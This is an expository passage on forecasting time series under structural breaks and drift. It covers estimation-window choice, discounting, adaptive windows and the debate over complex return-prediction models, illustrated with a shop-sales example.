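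Perron tested 14 US macroeconomic series for a random walk, allowing for a break at the 1929 crash, and rejected the random walk for 11 of them. Critics replied that Perron had picked the date after seeing the data. A test that searches for the most favourable date needs stronger evidence to reject, and the 10% threshold for its statistic moves from $-3.12$ to $-4.13$. Such tests remain unreliable in small samples. Perron (2017), in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, describes simulations by Quineche and Rodríguez in which one way of choosing the date produced badly wrong false-alarm rates, whether or not the series had a break.

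A short record makes the two explanations hard to separate even when there is no break. Stock reports that with 100 observations around a straight trend and a true $\rho$ of 0.9, a common version of the test rejects the random walk only 19% of the time, and the most powerful test of its type rejects it 27% of the time. Separating the explanations depends on how often the series returns to its trend, and a short record contains few returns. If the record also contains a jump, the jump could be one large shock to a random walk or a shift to a new level. Only a long stretch of data after the jump can show whether the series settles at that level.

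The choice strongly affects how uncertain a forecast is. Month-to-month changes in the shop's sales have a standard deviation of about 14 within each level. If sales follow a random walk with steps of that size, the error of a forecast twelve months ahead has a standard deviation of about 49. If the level stays at 120, a forecast from the average of the last twelve months has an error of only about 10 by the same measure. Stock warns that the smaller figure is too optimistic, since a series that has broken once may break again. Diebold and Inoue (2001), in *Long Memory and Regime Switching*, prove that even in very large samples, rare switches between regimes are also easily mistaken for long memory, meaning correlations that fade very slowly.

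### Why every method assumes a limit on change

More careful testing of the record cannot remove this uncertainty about the future. The argument has four premises:

1. At the forecast origin, the forecaster has a finite record of the past and no observation from the future.
2. For any continuation of that record, some process generates the record and then the continuation. To construct one, take any process that fits the record and change its rule from the next step on.
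3. Processes that differ only after the origin give the record the same probability, so the record favours none of them over the others.
4. A forecasting method computes its forecast from the record, so it gives the same forecast under all of these processes.

Suppose two processes fit 40 months of sales equally well, but average sales in month 41 are 120 under one and 500 under the other. Any single forecast then misses at least one of these averages by 190 or more. The two averages could be any distance apart, so no method can guarantee a limit on its error without ruling out some processes in advance. A longer record doesn't help, because processes that fit all of it equally well can still differ in the next month. Tests for change can find a past break but can't rule out one at the next step.

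It is reasonable to dismiss sales of 500 because the shop's sales have never changed that much. But doing so assumes that future changes will be about as large and as frequent as past ones, which is itself a limit on change. Forecasting is still possible, but the forecaster has to defend the choice of limit.

Žliobaitė shows how many possibilities an assumption has to exclude. If each observation can come from either of two sources, a record of length $t$ can follow $2^t$ patterns, which is about a trillion for the shop's 40 months. Most methods use one of four assumptions, and they give different forecasts for the shop a year ahead:

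| Assumption | Version for the shop | Expected sales in month 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Few breaks | The level stays where it is now | 120 |
| Bounded step-to-step change | The level moves by at most 1 unit a month | Between 108 and 132 |
| Recurrence | The level switches between 100 and 120 with probability 1/39 a month | 115 |
| Predictable path of change | A straight line fitted to all 40 months continues | 126 |

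According to Žliobaitė, researchers most often assume that the next observation comes from the same source as the latest one, and they rarely say so. This is the assumption that a series has few breaks, applied to a single step.

Theorists have most often studied bounded change. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) recounts the main result for yes-or-no predictions from independent observations. If consecutive distributions differ by at most $\Delta$, the achievable error is of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$, where $\nu$ measures how flexible the class of rules is. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, so the error does not shrink to zero however long the record becomes. Halving the error requires drift eight times slower. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that the learner doesn't need to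 know the speed of the drift beforehand.

### Measuring how much a distribution has changed

A limit on change needs a measure of change. The *Wasserstein-1 distance* is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a single variable with cumulative distribution functions $F_P$ and $F_Q$, it is

$$W_1(P, Q) = \int \lvert F_P(z) - F_Q(z) \rvert \, dz.$$

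For the shop's two levels it is 20 units, the size of the jump.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, $\sup_A \lvert P(A) - Q(A) \rvert$. If the shop's noise is normal, the event with the largest difference is sales above 110, which has a probability of 16% at the old level and 84% at the new one, so the total variation is 0.68. It can't exceed 1, so it is almost the same for a jump of 60 units (0.997) as for a jump of 600. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) points out that total variation also never falls as variables are added, which makes different amounts of drift harder to tell apart in data with many variables.

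Neither measure takes into account which models the forecaster is considering or how errors are scored. The *discrepancy* that Kuznetsov and Mohri define in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* does both. For a class of models $H$, a loss $L$ and weights $q_t$ on past observations, it is

$$\mathrm{disc}(q) = \sup_{h \in H}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L(h(x_{T+1}), y_{T+1}) \mid \text{past}\big] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(h(x_t), y_t) \mid \text{past before } t\big]\Big).$$

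The discrepancy is the largest amount by which any model's expected loss at the next step exceeds its weighted average expected loss in the past. Suppose the shop's manager considers only constant forecasts between 100 and 120, scored by squared error. With equal weights on all 40 months, the gap is largest for a forecast of 100, which has an average expected loss of 220 over the past months and an expected loss of 500 in month 41, so the discrepancy is 280. With all the weight on the last twelve months, the discrepancy is zero.

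The random walk shows why a loss-based measure suits forecasting better. Its next value can lie far from most of its past values, so both distances between them can be large. But if every model in the class forecasts the last value plus some constant, each model's errors have the same distribution at every step, and the discrepancy is zero. Kuznetsov and Mohri give a similar example, in which a value moves one step up or down a ring of numbers with fixed probabilities. The next value must be one of the current value's two neighbours, while past values cover the whole ring, so the total variation is large. The discrepancy depends on the class of models. It is zero for forecasts that are weighted averages of the two neighbours, but it can be positive if the weights don't have to add up to one, because a model's loss then depends on the value's position on the ring.

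The discrepancy is at most the total variation multiplied by the largest possible loss $M$, but Kuznetsov and Mohri call this limit "often too loose". For independent but drifting data, *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) obtained tighter error bounds by using discrepancy in place of a distance closely related to total variation.

The discrepancy still involves the unseen next observation, so Kuznetsov and Mohri split it into two parts. The first is the gap between the weighted past and the latest $s$ observations, which can be estimated from the record. The second is the gap between those $s$ observations and the next one. It can't be estimated from the record, but it is at most $\tfrac{s+1}{2} M\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest total variation between the conditional distributions at consecutive steps. With $s = 12$, keeping this bound below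 a tenth of $M$ requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.015 or less. The shop's record can show how the first 28 months differ from the last 12, but a limit on $\gamma$ that extends to month 41 has to come from outside the record.

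## How much of the past to use

The shop's manager has to assume some limit on change before choosing an estimation window. If they assume that breaks are few, they only have to choose how much data from before the latest break to include. For a single break in a mean, a short calculation gives the exact best amount.

### One break in a mean

Suppose the mean of a series jumped by $\delta$ exactly $n$ observations ago, and the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. The forecaster averages the $n$ observations since the break together with $m$ older ones, so a share $w = m/(n+m)$ of the window predates the break. The older observations centre on a mean that is $\delta$ away from the present one, which gives the average a bias of size $w\delta$. Its variance is $\sigma^2/(n+m)$, which equals $\sigma^2(1-w)/n$ because the newer observations make up a share $1-w$ of the window. Leaving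 aside the noise in the next observation, which no window can reduce, the expected squared error is

$$\text{error}(w) = w^2\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2(1-w)}{n}.$$

For small $w$ the bias term hardly grows, because it depends on $w^2$, while the variance falls at a constant rate. A little old data can therefore help even after a fairly large break. The derivative, $2w\delta^2 - \sigma^2/n$, is zero at

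$$w^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{2n\delta^2}.$$

If this gives 1 or more, every additional old observation reduces the error, and the forecaster should use all of them. With ten observations since the break and a noise variance of 1, the results are:

| Break $\delta$ | Best share $w^*$ | Old points to include | Error with them | Error without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
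| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 or 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 at most | 0.099 | 0.10 |

The gains look smaller once the error includes the noise in the next observation. In the first row, the total expected squared error falls from 1.10 to 1.06, less than 4%. For the shop, which has 12 months of data since a jump of twice the noise's standard deviation, $w^*$ is 0.01, so the manager can leave out the months before the jump.

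### Breaks in a regression

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, derive the same trade-off for a linear regression on several inputs. The coefficients change once, from $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$, and the noise variance may change at the same time. If the noise variance stays the same and the inputs vary as much before the break as after it, the best share of old data is

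$$w^* = \frac{x_T'\,\Sigma^{-1}x_T}{2n\,(\theta' x_T)^2}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\beta_2 - \beta_1}{\sigma},$$

where $x_T$ holds the current inputs and $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_t x_t'$ over the window. With a constant as the only input, this is the formula for the mean. The numerator is usually about as large as the number of inputs, so a model with more coefficients needs a larger share of old data. The denominator depends on how much the break changes the forecast at today's inputs. If the kiosk's sales per degree rise from 4 to 5, the forecast changes by 5 ice creams on a 5-degree day and by 25 on a 25-degree day, so old data are more useful for forecasting the cold day.

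They find that, in general, the best share of old observations is higher if the break in the coefficients is small, if the noise variance rises at the break, or if few observations have arrived since. The variance matters because less noisy observations each carry more information. In the example with $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the best number of old points rises from 2.5 to 3.3 if the old noise variance was half the present one, and falls to zero if it was twice the present one.

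The derivation assumes that the noise is serially uncorrelated, that no new break occurs at the forecast date, and that the inputs are *strictly exogenous*, meaning independent of the noise at every date. Strict exogeneity rules out any model that takes past values of the series as inputs, because those values contain past noise. Pesaran and Timmermann accept that this assumption often fails in practice, but make it to get results that are easy to interpret.

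The choice is harder when the data contain several breaks. If each break moves the coefficients further in the same direction, the earliest data are the least useful. If a second break reverses the first, the earliest data may be more useful than the data between the two breaks.

### When the break date is unknown

The formula for $w^*$ needs the date and size of the break, and the forecaster usually knows neither. Comparing the errors with and without old data shows why estimating them seldom helps. Using $m$ old observations is better than using none only if

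$$\delta^2 < \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\Big).$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the averages of the old and new observations. This difference is the natural estimate of the size of the break. Old data therefore help only when the break is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, and the forecaster can hardly tell such a break from no break. In the first row of the table, the break is 0.25 and its standard error is 0.35. More data after the break would make its size clearer but would also reduce the need for the old data.

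Pesaran and Timmermann ran simulations to measure how much this worsens forecasts. They generated pairs of series in which one helps to forecast the other, with 100 or 200 observations and a break a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The inputs included the previous value of the series being forecast, so the strict exogeneity assumption did not hold. They compared several methods over 5,000 simulated records for each setting. One estimates the break date and uses only later data. Another plugs estimates of the break's date and size into the formula for the best share. A third, *cross-validation*, sets aside the last 25% of the record, forecasts it with models fitted to data from many different starting dates, and keeps the starting date with the smallest error.

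The last method, *window averaging*, fits the same model from every possible starting date and takes the plain average of the forecasts. It needs no estimate of the break, only a minimum window length. The table gives mean squared errors relative to a model fitted to the whole record, for 100 observations with a break in the middle:

| Change at the break | Later data only, true date known | Later data only, date estimated | Cross-validation | Window averaging |
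|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Coefficient rises from 1 to 2 | 0.478 | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.546 |
| Noise standard deviation rises from 1 to 4 | 1.060 | 1.104 | 1.033 | 1.039 |

After the smaller coefficient break, window averaging was the best method that did not need the true date. After the larger one, the date was easy to estimate, and averaging did worse because it still included forecasts from windows full of old data. When only the noise changed, using the whole record was best. The formula did not achieve its theoretical gain because the size of the break still had to be estimated, and errors in that estimate outweighed the benefit. For the smaller break, its relative error was 0.868 with an estimated date and 0.808 with the true date, slightly worse in both cases than using only the later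 data.

Cross-validation works less well when the break is recent. With 25 of the 100 observations set aside and at least 10 needed for fitting, the latest starting date it can choose is observation 65. If the break came after observation 75, every candidate window contains old data. In that case, with the larger coefficient break, cross-validation's relative error was 0.559, compared with 0.400 when the break date was estimated and 0.369 when it was known. With the same settings, the shop's manager could not choose a window that starts after month 26, although the jump came after month 28.

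In *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick (2010) work out the exact errors of averaging forecasts from different window lengths when the mean has one break. The average always has less bias than the longest window, because some of the shorter windows contain no data from before the break, but its variance may be higher. With 100 observations and a break of one noise standard deviation ten observations ago, averaging over windows of 5 to 100 observations has an expected squared error of 1.51 times the noise variance, compared with 1.82 for the full record. With no break, averaging raises the expected squared error by 0.008 times the noise variance relative to the full record.

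They also compared window averaging with estimating the break date, in 10,000 simulated records. Averaging had lower error for breaks of up to 0.75 noise standard deviations, by between 0.11 and 0.16 of the noise variance. At one standard deviation, estimating the date had lower error. The shop's jump was two standard deviations, so averaging suits it poorly. Averaging the forecasts from all 40 possible windows gives an expected squared error of 153, about half the 298.5 of the 40-month average but well above the 108.3 of the correct twelve-month window.

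Averaging did less well in a test on real data than in the simulations. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures contracts for 20 stock indices. The root mean squared error of window averaging was about 3% lower than that of forecasts using only data after the last estimated break, but only 0.2% lower than that of forecasts using all past data. The second difference was not statistically significant for any of the 20 series. Weekly returns are so noisy that the choice of window hardly affects the total error.

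### Gradual drift

If the level drifts instead of jumping, there is no break date to find, but there is still a best window. Suppose the level moves by at most $\Delta$ per step and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An average of the last $k$ observations then has a bias of at most about $k\Delta$ and a typical noise error of $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the total error is at most of order

$$k\Delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

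The derivative is zero when $\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}k^{-3/2}$, which gives $k^* = (2\Delta)^{-2/3}$. Substituting this window into the sum gives an error of about $1.9\,\Delta^{1/3}$. With a drift of 0.01 per step, the best window is about 14 observations and the error is 0.41. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times as long, at about 54 observations. The error only halves, to 0.20.

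Steady drift is an easier case. Suppose the shop's level rose by one unit every month, with the same noise standard deviation of 10. An average of the last $k$ months then lags next month's level by $(k+1)/2$ units, and the best window is six months. Its expected squared error, excluding next month's noise, is 28.9, compared with 50.6 for twelve months. A rise of 12 units over a year is hard to see in such noisy figures, but ignoring it still increases the forecast error.

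Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, assume that a regression's coefficients follow a fixed smooth curve over the whole record of length $T$, and prove that the best window is of order $T^{2/3}$. This matches $\Delta^{-2/3}$ because a longer record spreads the same curve over more steps, so $\Delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Unlike Pesaran and Timmermann, they allow past values of the series as inputs and forecasts several steps ahead, but they exclude random walks.

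The theorem does not give the constant in front of $T^{2/3}$, so Inoue and colleagues estimate the window. They first test whether the coefficients are constant, and use the full record if the test does not reject constancy. Otherwise they choose a pilot window by cross-validation and fit coefficients that change linearly over time within it. The end of the linear fit estimates the present coefficients with less bias than a plain average would. They then choose the window whose ordinary fit gives the forecast closest to the one from the linear fit. The method tended to improve forecasts of US output growth and inflation, especially output growth, where the coefficients seem to change more.

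### Exponential discounting

A window gives full weight to its oldest observation and none to the one before. *Exponential discounting* replaces this cut-off with a gradual decline. Each observation's weight is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the next one's, where $\lambda$ is the forgetting factor, a number below 1. The forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda^T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\lambda^{T-j}y_j.$$

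The fraction in front makes the weights add up to one. Without it, the weights in a long record would add up to $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\lambda)$, which is the usual measure of the method's *memory*. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the memory is 20 observations. The latest 20 carry about 64% of the total weight and older data carry the rest, so the method is a soft window. The forecaster can update the forecast from its previous value without storing the old data.

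The equivalent window is longer than the memory. In a long record, the discounted average has a variance of $\sigma^2(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, the same as a plain average of $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ observations. For $\lambda = 0.95$ that is 39 observations, nearly twice the memory of 20. The average age of the data is also the same, at 19 steps, so the two averages have the same error under steady drift. For the shop whose level rises by one unit a month, the six-month window corresponds to $\lambda = 5/7$, or a memory of 3.5 months.

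The two differ after a break. If the level jumped $n$ steps ago, the soft window still gives the old data a total weight of about $\lambda^n$, so its bias fades gradually and never quite reaches zero. For the shop's jump of 20 units twelve months ago, three forgetting factors give the following results for month 41:

| Forgetting factor $\lambda$ | Memory in months | Weight on the first 28 months | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
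|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 7% | 1.9 | 11.1 | 113.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 27% | 29.5 | 5.4 | 134.9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 47% | 89.3 | 3.3 | 192.7 |

The best of these is close to the 108.3 of the twelve-month window, and the manager does not need to know the date of the jump. But the manager does need to choose $\lambda$ well, and the best choice depends on the size and date of the break. Pesaran and Pick compared forgetting factors of 0.95 and 0.99 with window averaging on a record of 100 observations. The factor of 0.95 did better than averaging after large breaks and worse after small ones, and 0.99 did the opposite.

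Window averaging is itself a soft window, because recent observations fall in more of the windows, including the shortest ones, where each observation counts most. When the manager averages all 40 windows, the latest month gets 10.7% of the weight and the oldest 0.06%. Unlike exponential discounting, window averaging has no forgetting factor to choose. In a stable series, a constant forgetting factor also keeps the estimate's variance above a fixed level, however long the record grows.

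### Windows that adapt to the data

A fixed window or forgetting factor suits one rate of change, but the rate itself may vary. Adaptive rules choose a new window at each forecast origin by comparing what long and short windows imply. Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, describe one such rule, which has four steps:

1. For each candidate length $k$, fit the model to the latest $k$ observations. For the shop, the fit is the average $\bar{y}_k$.
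2. For each shorter length $i$, score the long-window fit and the short-window fit on the latest $i$ observations. The short-window fit always scores at least as well, because it minimises the loss on exactly those observations. For averages scored by squared error, the gap is $(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y}_i)^2$.
3. Compare each gap with a threshold $\tau(i)$, set to about the largest gap that noise alone would produce. For averages, it shrinks in proportion to $1/i$.
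4. Use the longest window for which none of the gaps exceeds its threshold.

Huang and Wang summarise this as "expansion until proven guilty". Suppose the shop's threshold allows two averages to differ by two standard errors, or $20/\sqrt{i}$ units, and the noise happens to cancel within each average. All windows of up to 12 months then average 120. The 16-month window averages 115, which is 5 units below the 12-month average and within the permitted 5.8. The 17-month window averages 114.1, which is too far from 120, and longer windows are further still. The rule therefore uses 16 months, four of them from the old market. A forecast from that window has an expected squared error of 131.3, compared with 298.5 for the full record.

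The rule overshoots the break because it extends the window until the bias is distinguishable from noise. In the same example, the window would stop at 14 months with a threshold of one standard error and at 21 months with a threshold of three. In a stable series, however, noise would often exceed the lower threshold, and the rule would use too little data.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use the same comparisons a little differently. For each window they estimate the noise error and the bias, and they choose the window with the smallest sum. The estimated bias is the largest difference between the window's average and that of any shorter window, after subtracting the noise allowances of both. Their guarantee for a mean $\mu_t$ says that, with high probability,

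$$\lvert\hat{\mu}_t - \mu_t\rvert \;\lesssim\; \min_k\Big\{\max_{j \text{ in window } k}\lvert\mu_j - \mu_t\rvert + \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{k}\Big\},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the average noise variance in the window and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The right-hand side is the error limit that a forecaster would get by choosing the best window with full knowledge of the drift. After a single break, the rule does nearly as well as if it knew the date. Under bounded drift it achieves the $\Delta^{1/3}$ rate without knowing $\Delta$. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* gets a similar guarantee with a simpler search, which doubles the window until the latest $r$ and the latest $2r$ observations differ too much.

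Han and colleagues' proof assumes bounded losses, though it extends to unbounded losses with light tails, with an additional logarithmic factor. It also assumes that the batches of data are independent over time. If the noise is positively correlated, many random runs would exceed a threshold designed for independent data and be mistaken for changes in level.

The hidden factors matter most in short records. With 40 months and a failure probability of 10%, the rule allows a noise error of 11.4 units for the shop's 12-month average and 8.5 for its 40-month average, plus a further allowance for the range of the losses. The two averages differ by 14 units, less than the sum of the allowances, so the rule treats the whole difference as noise and keeps all 40 months. In their experiments, Han and colleagues made the rule less cautious by setting the range allowance to zero and using a higher failure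 probability.

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested window rules with their theoretical constants on a 500-point signal whose smoothness varied over time. The doubling rule's mean squared error was 0.512 at the lowest noise level and 0.514 when the noise was five times as large, so almost all of it was bias. The rule of Han and colleagues did somewhat better, with errors of 0.38 to 0.41.

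Baby and colleagues instead propose *wavelet* denoising, which splits the series into components at different time scales, removes the small ones as noise, and rebuilds the latest value from the rest. Its best version had errors of 0.02 to 0.13. Wavelets can follow a curve that a window would only average. On a signal that jumped between two levels, with the noise level unknown, this advantage disappeared and the window rules were sometimes slightly better.

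Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, instead estimate the threshold from the data with the *bootstrap*. For each reference window of $i$ observations, they draw many samples of size $i$ from it with replacement and refit the model to each. They measure how much higher each refitted model's loss is than the original model's on the window's observations, and set the threshold at a high quantile of these increases, such as the 90th percentile. For the shop's averages this amounts to about 1.6 standard errors. If the data are autocorrelated, they resample blocks of consecutive observations to preserve the dependence. For a single break in a mean, they prove that the rule rejects windows that reach too far past a large enough break, with probability approaching one as the sample grows. In simulations and on financial data, the method often did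 better than fixed windows and the rule with theoretical thresholds, but not in every scenario.

Tests on real data suggest that adaptive rules usually come close to the best fixed window without beating it by much. Han and colleagues used an adaptive rule to decide how many past months of validation data to count when choosing among ten models of Dubai apartment prices each month from 2008 to 2023. The rule's mean squared error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 to 0.095 for fixed validation windows, the longest of which did worst. They also estimated the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, which drifted slowly. There, the adaptive rule's excess error was 40% above that of the best fixed window and about a third of that of the shortest. The best window was short for the apartments and long for the preprints, so the rule's main benefit is that the forecaster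 doesn't have to know which length to use. Huang and Wang report a larger benefit for planning nurse numbers from emergency visits in New York City, where their rule cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with various benchmarks.

No adaptive window protects against the next change. Huang and Wang's guarantee for a single forecast covers the loss in the latest observed period. To extend it to a sequence of forecasts, they add a term for every jump between stable stretches. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. The shop's forecast for month 29 was too low by 20 units on average, whichever earlier months the manager used.

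The faster version of their rule also discards all data from before a detected shift. This saves computation, but the forecaster would need that data if an old regime returned. Capponi and colleagues suggest that long windows sometimes do well in recessions partly because an earlier crisis may resemble the current one more than the calm months just before it. Their procedure chooses the window and the model together. Because several windows often performed about equally well, it aims only to come close to the best fixed choice in hindsight.

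## Complex models and few observations

Shortening the estimation window removes outdated observations but leaves fewer to fit the model. The classical advice in that case is to keep the model simple. Since 2022, a group of finance researchers has argued for complex models instead, citing regressions with 12 observations and up to 12,000 inputs.

### The case for simple models

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, whose textbook popularised ARIMA models, advised using "the smallest possible number of parameters for adequate representations". Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) quote this rule and reject it in *The Virtue of Complexity*. The argument for the rule is that estimating each extra parameter adds variance to the forecast. Fitting $k$ coefficients by least squares to $n$ independent observations adds roughly $k\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error. With the shop's last twelve months and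 a noise variance of 100, each coefficient adds about 8.3, so it is worth including only if leaving it out would add more.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) presents a related argument from learning theory for preferring simple models as a means to an end. Forecasters who want a guarantee that the error on past data is close to the error on new data must choose from a simple class of models, or divide a complex class into simpler subclasses and penalise the more complex ones. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple.

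*Shrinkage* simplifies a model by pulling its coefficient estimates toward zero instead of deleting coefficients. In the earlier example with 36 months of sales, if the true seasonal effects have a variance of 30.6, using a separate average for each calendar month and ignoring the seasons both give an expected squared error of 33.3, not counting next month's noise. Halving each estimated seasonal effect reduces the error to 18.1. In general, the best factor to multiply the estimates by is the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance of the estimated ones, so noisier estimates need more shrinkage.

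*Ridge regression* does this for any set of inputs. It chooses the intercept $\beta_0$ and slopes $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(y_t - \beta_0 - x_t'\beta\big)^2 + z\sum_j \beta_j^2,$$

where a larger penalty $z$ means smaller slopes. The *LASSO* penalises the absolute values of the slopes instead and sets some of them exactly to zero. Under a penalty, the number of inputs is a poor measure of complexity. A better one is the *effective degrees of freedom*, $1 + \sum_j d_j^2/(d_j^2+z)$, where the $d_j^2$ are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, point out that a regression with 1,000 inputs and an enormous penalty has about one effective parameter, the intercept, while an unpenalised regression with 15 inputs has 16.

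Averaging several forecasts can also reduce variance. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 100 and 150. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give an error variance of 60, while equal weights give 62.5. But the forecaster must estimate the best weights from past errors. With 12 normally distributed past errors from each forecast, the estimated weights are so imprecise that the expected error variance is about 64.5, higher than with equal weights. Estimated weights do better only after about 23 past errors from each forecast. Real forecasts also share the error from noise in the outcome, which makes it even harder to tell which forecast is more accurate.

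### Comparisons at different training lengths

Tests on real series at first supported simple methods. In *Statistical and Machine Learning Forecasting Methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) compared eight statistical methods with popular machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. The statistical methods were more accurate at every horizon, but none of the series had more than 144 values.

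Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, varied the training length and found that statistical methods outperformed machine-learning ones only on very small samples. As the training set grew, machine-learning methods improved relative to statistical ones. A machine-learning method, an equal-weight average of many boosted-tree models, won the later M5 competition on forecasting daily Walmart sales. Each model was trained on the sales of many products, so it had far more data than a single series contains. Neither result is evidence that a flexible model can learn much from a dozen observations of one series.

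### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, claim that simple models "severely understate return predictability". They forecast the monthly return of the US stock market above the risk-free interest rate, using data from 1926 to 2020. Their most complex version works as follows:

1. Start with 15 predictors. Fourteen are standard ones such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation and interest rates, and the last is the previous month's market return.
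2. Draw 15 random weights, compute the weighted sum of the predictors, and take the sine and cosine of twice that sum. Repeating this 6,000 times gives 12,000 *random features*.
3. Regress the next month's return on these features, using only the latest 12 months.
4. Use the forecast as the size of the investment in the market, then move forward one month and repeat.

With 12,000 coefficients and 12 returns, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. The *ridgeless* regression chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. Malamud and colleagues judged the strategy partly by its *information ratio*, the average return that exposure to the market does not explain, divided by the volatility of that part of the return. With 12,000 features and 12 months of training data, the annual ratio was about 0.30,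 with a t-statistic of 2.8. Performance improved as they added features, and it was better with 12 months of training data than with longer windows. They also found that the strategy reduced its investment before recessions, and concluded that it "learns to divest".

Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that nobody knows the true rule linking predictors to returns. More features can approximate that rule more closely. The classical objection is that more coefficients mean more variance, but this holds only up to a point. In the simplest case, where the features are independent and have equal variance, the noise adds a variance of

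$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{features}}{\text{observations}} > 1,$$

to the forecast. This is enormous when the features barely outnumber the observations, because only one set of coefficients fits exactly and it may be extreme. With twice as many features as observations the added variance is $\sigma^2$, with ten times as many it is $\sigma^2/9$, and with 1,000 times as many it is about $\sigma^2/1000$. The regression has more and more ways to fit the past and can pick one with small coefficients. Researchers call this second fall in error *double descent*.

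The low variance doesn't show that the regression has found a signal. The variance falls in the same way when the features have no relation to returns, because the forecast approaches a constant. The theory also depends on the small models being wrong. *Virtue of Complexity* (양, 2025) summarises results showing that the expected Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility) rises with complexity when each model omits some of the true signals. When the model contains all of them, the ratio falls as the number of parameters per observation grows.

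### A momentum rule in disguise

*Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reported that at least six papers had challenged these findings by August 2025. *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) gave the most detailed explanation of where the profits came from.

Nagel's argument starts with algebra. Let $Z$ be the table of features in the training window, with one row per month, $r$ the 12 returns that followed, and $z_t$ the current features. The ridgeless coefficients are $Z'(ZZ')^{-1}r$, so the forecast is

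$$\hat r_{t+1} = w'r, \qquad w' = z_t'Z'(ZZ')^{-1}.$$

The forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the 12 past returns. The weights depend on how similar each past month's features are to the current ones, not on the returns. Any linear regression also forecasts with a weighted sum of past outcomes whose weights come from the inputs, so this alone is not a flaw, but it matters which months receive the weight.

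With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months depends almost entirely on the distance between their 15 original predictors $x$:

$$z_t'z_{t-k} \approx \exp\big(-2\lVert x_t - x_{t-k}\rVert^2\big).$$

The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1, and almost zero at a distance of 2. Most of the predictors change slowly. For example, the month whose dividend-price ratio is closest to today's is usually last month. Recent returns therefore get the largest weights, and the strategy invests more after recent gains, which makes it a *momentum* strategy. In periods when the predictors fluctuate less, all 12 months are similar to the present, so all the weights are larger and the strategy invests more. This explains why it reduced its investment before recessions without learning anything about recessions.

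Given several decades of data, the same method would sensibly average the returns that followed past months with similar predictors, however long ago those months were. With a 12-month window, it can only use months from the past year.

Malamud and colleagues also rescale every feature within each window, so the formula above does not hold exactly. Nagel found that a slightly shifted version of it gives forecasts with a correlation of 0.93 with theirs. Nagel then wrote down a rule that needs no regression at all:

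$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{V_t}\times\frac{12\,r_t + 11\,r_{t-1} + \dots + 2\,r_{t-10} + r_{t-11}}{78}.$$

Here $V_t$ is the variance of the predictors over the past year, averaged across all 15. The rule invests more after recent gains and when $V_t$ is low.

To see whether the regression had learned that momentum pays, Nagel changed the data in two ways. The first change added artificial noise to the market's returns, built so that gains tend to reverse within two months. The second left the returns alone and replaced the predictors. Nagel fitted an AR(1) model to each predictor, flipped the signs of its shocks at random, and rebuilt the series. This preserves the predictors' persistence and their calm and volatile periods but destroys most of the information they might hold about returns. The table gives the information ratio of each strategy:

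| Data | 12,000 random features | Similarity formula | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.255 | 0.306 | 0.388 |
| Returns that tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.185 | −0.432 |
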